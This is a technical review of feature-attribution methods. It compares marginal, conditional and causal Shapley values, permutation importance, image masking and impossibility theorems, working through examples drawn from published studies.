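In the first, Chen and colleagues used data from 25,535 people in a US health survey to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). Marginal replacement gave BMI no credit. Conditional replacement gave it some, because BMI correlates with features the model uses, and the relative importance of the other features fell. When they computed conditional attributions for only the model's four features,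 they got different numbers again. A conditional explanation therefore depends on which features the analyst includes, even features the model never receives.

For the second study, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They asked which attributions would be more useful to applicants the lender had turned down. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution, set up to ten of the top features to their average values, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking.

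This result was almost inevitable because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. Setting a feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the feature's marginal attribution, so the marginal ranking puts the most effective changes first. The study still illustrates well what marginal attributions are for, and *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends them in the same situation. But the experiment only changes entries on a form, whereas an applicant who takes a new job to raise her income also resets her years in the job to zero, and a lender's model may respond to both changes.

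The third study aimed to find the genes that determine a patient's response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding some noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked all the genes by the average size of their attributions. At every position in the ranking, conditional replacement had found more of the 40 genes than marginal replacement.

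Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it keeps the wrong one, the true gene has a coefficient of zero and gets no credit under marginal replacement. Conditional replacement gives the true gene some credit, but it also gives some to the wrong gene, so the attributions don't show which of the two matters.

Chen and colleagues also found a simpler solution. They used marginal replacement and switched from Lasso to Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. This worked about as well as Lasso with conditional replacement. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

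Conditional replacement is only partly "true to the data", because it uses the correlations among features but not the outcomes. In the mortality study, conditional attributions reflect how BMI varies with waist circumference and how the model responds to waist circumference. Whether people with a high BMI died sooner affects the attributions only through the model's coefficients, and if those are wrong, the attributions will be wrong about mortality too.

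Conditional replacement also needs a distribution that nobody knows. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in a dataset will have exactly that height, so there is almost nobody to average over. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* considers the extreme case where none of a person's values occurs elsewhere in the data. Revealing any one feature then identifies that person, so the first feature revealed gets the entire attribution. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

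Analysts estimate the conditional averages by averaging over similar people, assuming a Gaussian distribution, or training a second model. Chen and colleagues warn that these estimates are hard to check because the true averages are unknown except in very simple cases. A strange conditional attribution may therefore come from a poor estimate rather than from the black box.

Marginal replacement avoids this difficulty but creates another, since it can combine values that never occur together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices have serious drawbacks. The 2022 survey responds that the dilemma isn't unique to Shapley values. Ordinary regression also divides credit among correlated features somewhat arbitrarily, because quite different coefficients can give equally accurate predictions.

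### Checking for discrimination

Suppose the bank removes sex from its data before training a model. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that this doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other features can act as proxies, carrying much of the same information. In the loan example, let the 80% and 40% above be the shares of men and women who earn at least £30,000. Men then score 69 on average and women 57, although the model never receives anyone's sex.

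Marginal replacement gives sex an attribution of zero, which is correct but could reassure an auditor too much. Conditional replacement gives it a non-zero attribution, and Chen and colleagues suggested in 2020 that auditors could use this to find hidden bias. They also acknowledged that there are simpler methods, such as checking correlations, and here comparing the averages of 69 and 57 is enough.

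An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and conclude from the non-zero attribution that the model uses sex. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* warns against this. Conditional attributions can't show whether a model uses a feature. In Janzing's two-input example, conditional replacement gives both inputs 1/4 for the original model, $f=x_1$, and also for a model that returns the second input, $f=x_2$. It averages only over cases that occur in the data, and the two models agree on all of them. Any two models that agree on every real case therefore get the same conditional attributions, even if one uses a protected feature and the other doesn't.

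Marginal replacement does distinguish the two models. It gives the two features attributions of 1/2 and 0 in the first model, and 0 and 1/2 in the second. It can do so because it queries the models on combinations such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

A conditional attribution of zero doesn't rule out the model using a proxy for the feature either. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) construct a linear model that uses only $x_1$, which is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The protected feature is $x_2=x_1^2$, so it is either 1 or 4. The marginal attribution of $x_2$ is zero because the model doesn't use it. Its conditional attribution is also zero, because $x_1$ averages 0 whether $x_2$ is 1 or 4, so learning $x_2$ doesn't change the expected output.

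Yet the model can treat the groups very differently. If the output is $x_1$ and the bank approves anyone above 1.5, half of the people with $x_2=4$ get a loan, but nobody with $x_2=1$ does. The conditional attribution doesn't show this because it depends only on differences in the average output.

Mougan and colleagues propose looking at the attributions of all the other features instead. They train a second model to predict a person's protected group from those attributions, and treat better-than-chance accuracy as evidence of unequal treatment. In four prediction tasks on US census data, the kind of replacement they used made almost no difference. On the income task, for instance, the two versions of the test gave the same accuracy score to five decimal places (0.73644, where 0.5 is chance). The second model's coefficients also barely changed, apart from one reversed sign that looks like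 a misprint. The two sets of attributions were probably almost identical, so the comparison is weak evidence about data with stronger correlations.

### Adding a causal graph

Whether an explanation should credit years in the job might also depend on why long-serving applicants earn more. Employers may raise people's pay as they stay, or people may stay because the pay is good. Neither marginal nor conditional replacement distinguishes between these two cases.

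Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third definition that does:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

This looks the same as the formula Janzing and colleagues used to defend marginal replacement, but $do$ has a different meaning here. Heskes and colleagues imagine changing the applicant's real circumstances, rather than a number on the application, and let other features change as a result.

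If long service raises pay, setting the applicant's years in the job to six makes a high income more likely. Her causal attributions are 10.3 for income, 13.3 for debt and 3.3 for years in the job, as with conditional replacement. If high pay lengthens service instead, with the same model and data, setting her years in the job does not change her income, and the attributions are 14, 13 and 0, as with marginal replacement.

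Heskes and colleagues work through four possible reasons for a correlation. Their model is $f=\beta x_2$, which ignores $x_1$, and in the data the average of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The table shows how much credit $x_1$ gets:

| Reason for the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ affects $x_2$ | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ |
| $x_2$ affects $x_1$ | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | 0 |
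| Something else affects both | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ |

They also split each causal attribution into the feature's direct effect through the model and its indirect effect through changes in other features. All of $x_1$'s credit in the table is indirect. Marginal replacement can detect only direct effects.

Heskes and colleagues' real-world example is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. The marginal attributions were nearly the same for both days, with temperature contributing most. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal attributions differed between the two days because they included the effects of both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find this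 closer to how people explain things, though they note that user studies would have to confirm it.

An earlier proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, uses causal knowledge differently, by averaging only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies it to genetic data with conditional replacement, and states that under marginal replacement the restriction on orders makes no difference. This holds for models that add up separate effects, but not for models in which features interact. Heskes and colleagues give a counterexample with two independent inputs, so marginal and conditional replacement are the same. The model returns 1 if exactly one input is 1, and in that case each input normally gets an attribution of 1/4. If an analyst declares that the first input comes before the second, the attributions change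 to 0 and 1/2, even though neither input affects the other.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) addresses a different problem, using the example of a doctor who tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose after the patient has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose. With the numbers the paper assumes, a glucose reading of 130 means a 97% chance of diabetes if carbohydrate intake was 30, but a 0.2% chance if it was 90, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Conventional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, as if it protected against diabetes.

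Their solution is to measure how much information a feature gives about the outcome when someone has *set* the other features rather than observed them. If someone set the glucose reading artificially, the doctor would learn nothing about diabetes from breakfast, so breakfast gets an attribution of zero, while blood glucose keeps its positive attribution.

Martin and Haufe object that causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative attribution, which they call false. The attribution is correct about the model, though it would be false as a statement about diabetes. Any good model that predicts diabetes from these two features has to lower its estimate when the same glucose reading follows a larger breakfast, and an analyst who increases the breakfast entry will see the estimate fall. The cc-Shapley definition replaces the model's output with the actual outcome, so it is more a way to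 study that outcome than a third way to explain a given model.

Both causal methods need information that the black box can't supply. Heskes and colleagues' method needs at least a partial ordering of the features from causes to effects. For features with no clear order, it also needs to know whether the correlation comes from a common cause or from mutual influence. Martin and Haufe's method needs a full causal graph that includes the outcome, and assumes that the graph omits no common causes. Martin and Haufe recovered such graphs from data in simulations of linear systems, but say that finding a valid graph usually takes expert knowledge. Chen and colleagues' 2022 survey recommends marginal and conditional replacement over the causal versions for most practical work, because nobody knows the causal graph in the vast majority of applications.

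## What happens when perturbed samples are unlike the training data?

Marginal replacement can combine values that never occur together. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of a model whose features include sex and pregnancy. Suppose an analyst has records of 500 men and 500 women, and 50 of the women are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column reassigns those 50 entries at random, so about 25 go to men. The analyst then judges the importance of pregnancy partly from the model's predictions for pregnant men.

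Shuffling a feature's values can create impossible records. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. In some datasets, hardly any shuffled record is possible. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) concerns telescopes that record flashes of light in the atmosphere. Analysts compute the density feature of a flash's image from the image's size, width and length, so shuffling density alone produces records that contradict the formula.

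A model still returns a prediction for a pregnant man, but nothing in its training data makes that prediction sensible. One decision tree might split on pregnancy first and give every pregnant patient the same prediction. Another might split on sex first and check for pregnancy only among women. The two trees can agree on every patient in the records, yet the first gives a pregnant man the same prediction as a pregnant woman, while the second predicts as if he were not pregnant.

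When perturbed samples are unlike the training data, the model extrapolates, applying patterns from that data to a region the data didn't cover. Sarpong and Commey point out that perturbation methods assume the model behaves well there.

### Ten features, two of them correlated

Hooker and Mentch measured the effect of extrapolation on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was

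$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon,$$

with every feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a small amount of noise $\varepsilon$. The features were independent, except that in half of the tests $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch simulated 50 datasets of 2,000 observations. They fitted a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network to the data, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

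The first five features have the same coefficient, so they should rank equally. With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. With the correlation, the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

A theorem explains why the linear models were unaffected. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the permutation importance of feature $j$, averaged over all shuffles, is

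$$2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_{i}(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient and $\bar x_j$ the feature's average. Shuffling changes each prediction by the coefficient times the difference between two values of the same feature, and the average squared difference between two randomly chosen values is twice the variance. The other features don't enter the formula, so it makes no difference whether they correlate with this one. In the simulation it gives about 0.17 per observation for a coefficient of 1 and 0.24 for a coefficient of 1.2. The linear model extrapolates too, but it extends the same straight line into the empty regions, and here the true relationship is also a straight line.

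Hooker and Mentch conclude that permutation importance is misleading when features are correlated and the model is flexible, which is a common combination. More data helped only partly. In a second version of the simulation, they lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so that the correct average rank was 4 on a scale where 10 is the most important. The inflation disappeared in large samples when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the average rank fell as the samples grew and never went below 5, even with 5,000 observations.

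The result for neural networks may depend on how well the network fits. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test with different software, and only the forest gave the correlated pair inflated importance scores. Their network's average squared error on new data was about 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the forest. The variance of the noise is also 0.01, so the network had learned the true formula almost perfectly and apparently extrapolated well.

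### How an irrelevant feature comes to look important

Hooker and Mentch used a simpler case to trace the inflation in forests. The outcome is $x_1$ plus a little noise, $x_2$ has no effect, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests on 200 points and repeated this 100 times.

A decision tree divides the training cases into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the leaf that a new case falls into. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. $x_2$ is usually high when $x_1$ is high, so splitting on $x_2$ separates high outcomes from low ones almost as well as splitting on $x_1$. Some of the trees therefore split on $x_2$.

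In a forest of two trees, one tree might predict 0.25 if $x_1$ is below 0.5 and 0.75 otherwise, while the other applies the same rule to $x_2$. For a case with both features at 0.1, both trees predict 0.25. If shuffling changes $x_2$ to 0.9, the expected outcome is still 0.1, because $x_2$ has no effect on it. But the tree that splits on $x_2$ now predicts 0.75, so the forest's prediction doubles to 0.5. Shuffling $x_1$ would change the prediction in the same way, so the two features look equally important.

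Real trees have many more splits, but they have the same problem. There are almost no training cases near (0.1, 0.9), so a leaf that contains this point must extend far enough to include some. Those cases may lie near (0.1, 0.1) or near (0.9, 0.9), depending on the tree. Hooker and Mentch found that the forests followed $x_1$ fairly well where there were data, but responded to both features outside that region, where shuffling puts many of the test points. If the features had been independent, there would have been training cases all around (0.1, 0.9), and the forest could have learned that the outcome there is about 0.1.

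In the ten-feature simulation, both correlated features affect the outcome, but both looked too important. This is partly because they rise and fall together, so their joint effect is stronger than that of most single features, and the trees split on one or the other more often. Neural networks can also make a feature look important, but because their predictions are unstable where there is no data. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind, the predictions varied far more from network to network in the empty corners than among the data.

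### Real behaviour that never occurs in use

The forest does respond to $x_2$, however. It predicts a higher value for (0.1, 0.9) than for (0.1, 0.1), so the permutation score is faithful to the forest's input-output function. The score is wrong only if it is read as an account of what determines the outcome.

This is correct, and Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) allow for it in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a revised version of the same paper. They distinguish learning about the underlying relationship, which is their interest, from a "model audit", which summarises how a fixed model behaves. The bias they measured concerns learning about the relationship.

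But impossible samples can also mislead an auditor. A bank that never receives an application from a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job will never act on the model's output for one. A permutation score averages the model's responses to possible and impossible applications without showing how much each contributed. A high score for age might mean that age affects the model's output for real applicants, or only for applicants who can't exist.

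Some auditors care about strange inputs, perhaps because staff mistype figures or future applicants may differ from past ones. They would learn more by submitting the inputs that worry them than by averaging over random combinations. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, warn that a classifier can discriminate on real inputs while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

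### Retraining without the feature

The most direct way to avoid impossible inputs is to delete the feature, train a new model and see how much accuracy falls. The drop measures how much the feature adds to what a model can learn from the data. But this explains the new model, and the bank wants to know about the one it has already bought and may be unable to retrain.

A feature's measured importance can depend heavily on whether the model is retrained after the feature is shuffled. Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it and kept the same forest, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new one. Presumably the new forest could recover most of the information from other features, such as the season. Both results can be true, since a model may rely heavily on a feature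 even if a retrained model could predict nearly as well without it.

For the same reason, retraining can make important features look unimportant. If a dataset contains two identical copies of income, deleting either one doesn't reduce the retrained model's performance, so both get a score of zero. According to Hooker and colleagues, the most reliable check for this is to remove correlated features together and then retrain.

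Shuffling a feature before retraining, instead of deleting it, keeps the number of features constant but can make irrelevant features look useful. Hooker and colleagues added irrelevant features that correlated with the real ones and tested whether the added features improved the predictions. The test should give a false positive about 5% of the time, but with shuffled replacements the rate was often far higher, especially when there were many irrelevant features. The rate stayed near 5% when the replacements preserved the correlations.

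### Restricting the shuffle

An analyst who wants to keep the original model can shuffle pregnancy only among women, or income only among people with similar jobs. This applies conditional replacement to permutation importance. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) offers several ways to draw the new values.

With many features, however, few cases are alike in every respect. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that the groups must then be so broad that shuffling within them may still require substantial extrapolation, and that conditional shuffling can greatly underestimate the importance of correlated features. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that the true conditional importance of $x_1$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.9, which puts it below $x_7$, whose coefficient is half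 as large. The low value correctly measures what $x_1$ adds to the other features, but it would be a poor guide to how strongly the model responds to $x_1$.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a different way to restrict the shuffle:

1. Convert each feature to a standard normal scale according to its rank, so that the median becomes 0.
2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others, and record how far each actual value is from its prediction.
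3. Shuffle these differences among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

An applicant with long service thus keeps the income typical for long service, plus or minus someone else's deviation from what is typical. Because the last step works by rank, no new value can fall outside the observed range.

They tried this on a dataset of 506 records of house values in Boston, using a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the feature ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the model's mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is 84, so the model did much worse on the shuffled data than guessing the average value for every house. With the restricted shuffle, the importance of ZN fell from 220 to 0.72, and that of the crime rate from 95 to 0.65. Property tax and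 access to highways became the most important features.

SHAP had similar trouble with this model. House 63 was worth $8,800, and the model predicted $6,000, but the SHAP value for property tax was $448,000. One of the predictions used to calculate it was −$1 million.

The theorem about linear models doesn't apply here, because it covers models that add up separate effects, and this one multiplies features together. The products can become very large for unusual combinations of feature values. A random forest predicts averages of observed outcomes, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes. Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect on the forest they trained on the same data, although in the ten-feature simulation the forest was the model that went wrong. So it is hard to tell from the type of model alone whether its explanations are reliable.

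The new method guarantees realistic data only if the features have a Gaussian copula, which means roughly that they are jointly Gaussian after step 1. The ten-feature simulation was built to have this property, so the method's good results there were to be expected. Real data may not have it. Borgonovo and colleagues also tested a second method with a similar guarantee, which generates artificial copies of the features ("knockoffs") that keep their correlations. It gave ZN an importance of 54, compared with 0.72 from the first method, for the same model and data.

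### On-manifold Shapley values

Real data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and researchers call this part the data manifold. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes Shapley values as on-manifold if they use conditional replacement and off-manifold if they use marginal replacement.

They compared the two on a task with a known answer. Each of 10,000 artificial cases had 20 features. In a normal case, the features were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were close to one of these values and the other 15 were close to the other. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to the first five features.

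Marginal replacement failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds when the data had the most. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement fails because it creates new outliers, which distort the attributions. Suppose an analyst reveals only a few of an outlier's normal features, all close to 1, and takes the rest from a random case. Half the time, the random case has values close to 0, so the mixture is also an outlier. The model correctly flags it, even though none of the original outlier's five abnormal features was revealed.

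Frye and colleagues could use the exact distribution here because they had designed the data. For real data they proposed two approximations. One trains a generative model to fill in the hidden features. The other trains a second network to predict the black box's average output directly from the revealed features. They measured how far each estimate was from the black box's output on the complete input:

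| Data | Marginal | Generative model | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone shells | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

For drug use, they could also calculate the best possible result, 0.0436, and direct prediction nearly reached it. Direct prediction needed about a tenth as many queries as the generative model for the same precision. These figures show how well each method estimates the conditional average, which minimises this error by definition, but they can't show that it is the right thing to estimate.

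Both methods add a model that may have its own faults and, as Sarpong and Commey note, needs checking. An analyst can reuse the generative model for any black box trained on the same data, but direct prediction requires training a new network for each black box.

### Masked images

LIME usually hides patches of an image by painting them a plain colour such as black or grey, and a photograph with half of its patches missing isn't close to any ordinary photograph. For images, this casts doubt on Hooker and Mentch's view that local methods such as LIME avoid extrapolation because they query the model close to a real input.

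*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on images with patches blacked out. The network correctly recognised a photograph of a flatworm, but with some patches missing it answered "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which ones. It was apparently responding to the pattern of black squares. Across 10,000 images, blacking out patches shifted its predictions towards a few classes such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of an image was black, the predictions had little to do with what was still visible.

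This made LIME's explanations less reliable. Jain and colleagues produced them with eight different mask colours and compared the patches that each version ranked highest. The versions agreed barely more than random explanations would. In another test, blacking out the patches that LIME ranked as most important changed the prediction about as quickly as blacking out random patches.

Sridhar and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An attribution method would attribute the diagnosis to those irrelevant parts.

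A vision transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches, so an analyst can leave some out entirely. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer with patches removed mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related one, and that LIME's explanations of it clearly beat random ones. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, however, need a complete rectangle of pixels. For these networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose masking the intermediate values as well, which requires access to the network's internals. They also warn that a mask's shape can reveal what it hides, as when a mask that exactly covers a bird still shows the bird's outline.

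Jain and colleagues also repaired ResNet-50 by retraining it on images with half of the patches missing, but this took about 20 hours on four graphics processors and again produced a different model. Sridhar and colleagues offer a correction that takes less computation. They leave the network unchanged and apply a linear adjustment to its outputs, fitted so that the prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the complete one. This reduced the shift towards particular classes, often by more than retraining did. But the prediction for the complete image is the target even when the mask covers the tumour, so the adjustment might also hide some changes that an explanation should show.

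Part of a model's response can depend on the masking procedure. *DECAF* (You, 2026) took pairs of images with the same object and different backgrounds, uncovered both images step by step, and recorded the difference between the two predictions at each step. Changing only how the images were uncovered increased the total response by nearly 80%, but the part that agreed with the difference between the complete images hardly changed. In pairs whose complete images gave almost the same prediction, the response grew more than fourfold. *DECAF* also notes that such a response need not come from unrealistic inputs, since a model may just be uncertain.

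### Filling in images with generative models

Instead of painting over a patch, an analyst can have a generative model produce realistic variations of the image. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, built a version of LIME that does this. They tested it on a network that classifies hair colour in portraits of celebrities, and scored how far each kind of perturbed image was from the training data:

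| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Real portraits | 413 |
| Variations from a normalizing flow (a type of generative model) | 398 |
| Variations from a diffusion model | 415 |
| Patches replaced by their average colour | 423 |
| Patches blurred | 496 |
| Patches painted grey | 611 |
| Unrelated photographs from another dataset | 640 |
| Patches painted black | 717 |

By this measure, a portrait with black patches is less like the training data than a photograph of something else. Black patches also made the classifier more likely to answer "black hair". Replacing each patch with its average colour takes little computation and did nearly as well as the generative models, although the variations were less diverse.

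Generating 1,000 images took about 2 seconds with ordinary masks, 5 with the flow model and 35 with the diffusion model. The generative models also need the classifier's training data, or similar data, which the buyer of a black-box model may not have.

The new explanations look more sensible because they overlapped more with the areas people had marked as hair, but this doesn't show that they describe the classifier better, since it may rely on something other than hair. Ademi and colleagues tested this more directly by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and observing how the prediction changed. Each method tended to do best when the deleted pixels were filled in the same way as in its own perturbed samples.

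Using generated images also brings back the problem of correlated features. Ademi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. The generative model would always change hair and eye color together, so the explanation would highlight the eyes even if the classifier used only hair color. The researchers accept this and describe their method as explaining the model and the data together.

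## Can attributions predict how the model will behave?

A pay rise wouldn't help the applicant who scores 90, even though income has the highest Shapley value of her three features. Her income of £45,000 has a Shapley value of 30 compared with the reference applicant's £20,000, but the model gives points for an income of at least £30,000 and nothing extra above that. Her score would fall by 40 points, not 30, if she earned £20,000, so the Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of a lower income either.

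*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attributions from SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to changes near an input, unless the analyst knows something more about the model.

### One attribution, many behaviours

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output over the baseline, which is the distribution $\mu$ that supplies the replacement values:

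$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[f(X)\bigr].$$

Suppose a model adds up separate functions of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. A linear attribution method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with marginal replacement are complete and linear, but LIME isn't complete. Conditional replacement breaks linearity when features are correlated, because it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature whose own function is zero.

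If a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. Let the baseline be the single value 0 and the input be 1. Every complete method must then return $f(1)-f(0)$, whatever the function does in between or beyond:

| Function | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x)=x$ | 1 | +1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x=0.75$, then falls through 1 at $x=1$ | 1 | −2 |
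| $10x(1-x)$ | 0 | −10 |
| Falls from 3 to 0.75 at $x=0.75$, then follows $f(x)=x$ | −2 | +1 |

The first two functions get the same attribution, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The third is the most sensitive of the four at the input but gets an attribution of zero. The fourth is identical to the first above $x = 0.75$, yet its attribution is negative.

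All of these attributions are calculated correctly. The second function's attribution of 1 is the difference between its outputs at 1 and at 0. Integrated gradients gives the same number by averaging the slope, which is +2 for the first three quarters of the way from 0 to 1 and −2 for the last quarter. The mistake is to use this number to predict what happens when $x$ moves a little from 1.

Linearity extends the example to any number of features. In a model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the attribution of feature $j$ has to be $f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. Raising or lowering $f_j$ only at values far from $x_j$ can therefore change the attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

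This works only if the baseline extends outside the neighbourhood, since otherwise a distant change to $f_j$ wouldn't affect the average. The model class must also contain such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that it can represent piecewise linear functions, which is true of neural networks with ReLU units (units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged).

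### The theorem as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues frame their result as a hypothesis test. An analyst wants to know, for example, whether a model's output changes as feature $j$ varies within $\delta$ of $x_j$. The null hypothesis is that the model is flat there, and the alternative is that it varies substantially. The analyst sees only the attributions and may use any rule that turns them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

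The rule's specificity is the probability that it doesn't reject when the model is flat, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects when the model varies. A perfect rule would score 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability $p$ has a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

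$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

The reason is that for a flat model, we can construct a varying model with the same attributions. The rule gets the same information about both, so it must reject with the same probability $p$. Its specificity is therefore at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$. The same argument applies to other questions about local behaviour, such as whether the output rises or falls with income. Interpreting a positive attribution as "more would help" gives the right answer for the first function in the table and the wrong answer for the second.

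Both quantities refer to the model in each group on which the rule does worst, so the theorem doesn't show that a rule fails for most models, or for the models people actually train. A bank that knows its scores never fall as income rises can rule out the second function.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues used real data to test whether models in practice resemble the worst case. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy, computed SHAP values and integrated gradients for various features, and compared these with how the networks behaved near each input.

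They tested whether attributions could be used to answer two practical questions. The first, "recourse", is whether the network's output rises or falls as a feature increases, which a rejected loan applicant would ask. The second, "spurious features", is whether the network responds to a feature at all, which a developer might ask about a watermark in photographs. The datasets included wine measurements for the first question and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for the second.

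Bilodeau and colleagues found that the tests' combinations of sensitivity and specificity were close to those of random guessing. Some tests were right more than half the time, but only because one answer was more common than the other. If the output rises with a feature in 70% of cases, someone who always answers "rising" is right 70% of the time without looking at any attribution.

This is better evidence against the everyday use of SHAP than the theorem alone, because nobody designed these networks to be misleading. But the researchers published the results as curves rather than as one figure per dataset, so readers can't easily tell how large an advantage over guessing the tests could have missed. The results also concern neural networks and changes of a particular size, so they don't show that attributions would do equally badly for a simpler model, such as a linear regression, where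 the sign of the slope and the average value of the feature determine the sign of the attribution.

### What else the analyst needs to know

A gradient, the list of a model's slopes at an input, isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The gradient gives the correct slopes for the four functions in the table, so Bilodeau and colleagues make an exception for gradients when the changes are very small. But a gradient doesn't show how small the changes must be for its predictions to hold. For the second function, the slope of −2 correctly predicts that lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.9 will raise the output from 1 to 1.2. For $x=0.5$ it predicts an output of 2, but the true output is 1.

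*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what an analyst must know in advance for an explanation to help. The analyst starts with a set of functions the model might be, such as all decision trees. The prediction for one applicant rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other applicants that was still possible before the explanation.

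By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the analyst knows only that the model is differentiable and that its steepness is limited. They become informative if the analyst also knows that the slope changes only gradually. SHAP with marginal replacement is uninformative for decision trees unless the analyst knows a limit on their depth.

The proof for trees uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with her. A deep enough tree can put each of the other sampled applicants in a separate tiny leaf that contains no inputs sharing a feature value with her. It can then give those applicants any scores without changing her SHAP values. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so it can't give each of them a separate leaf once the sample is large enough.

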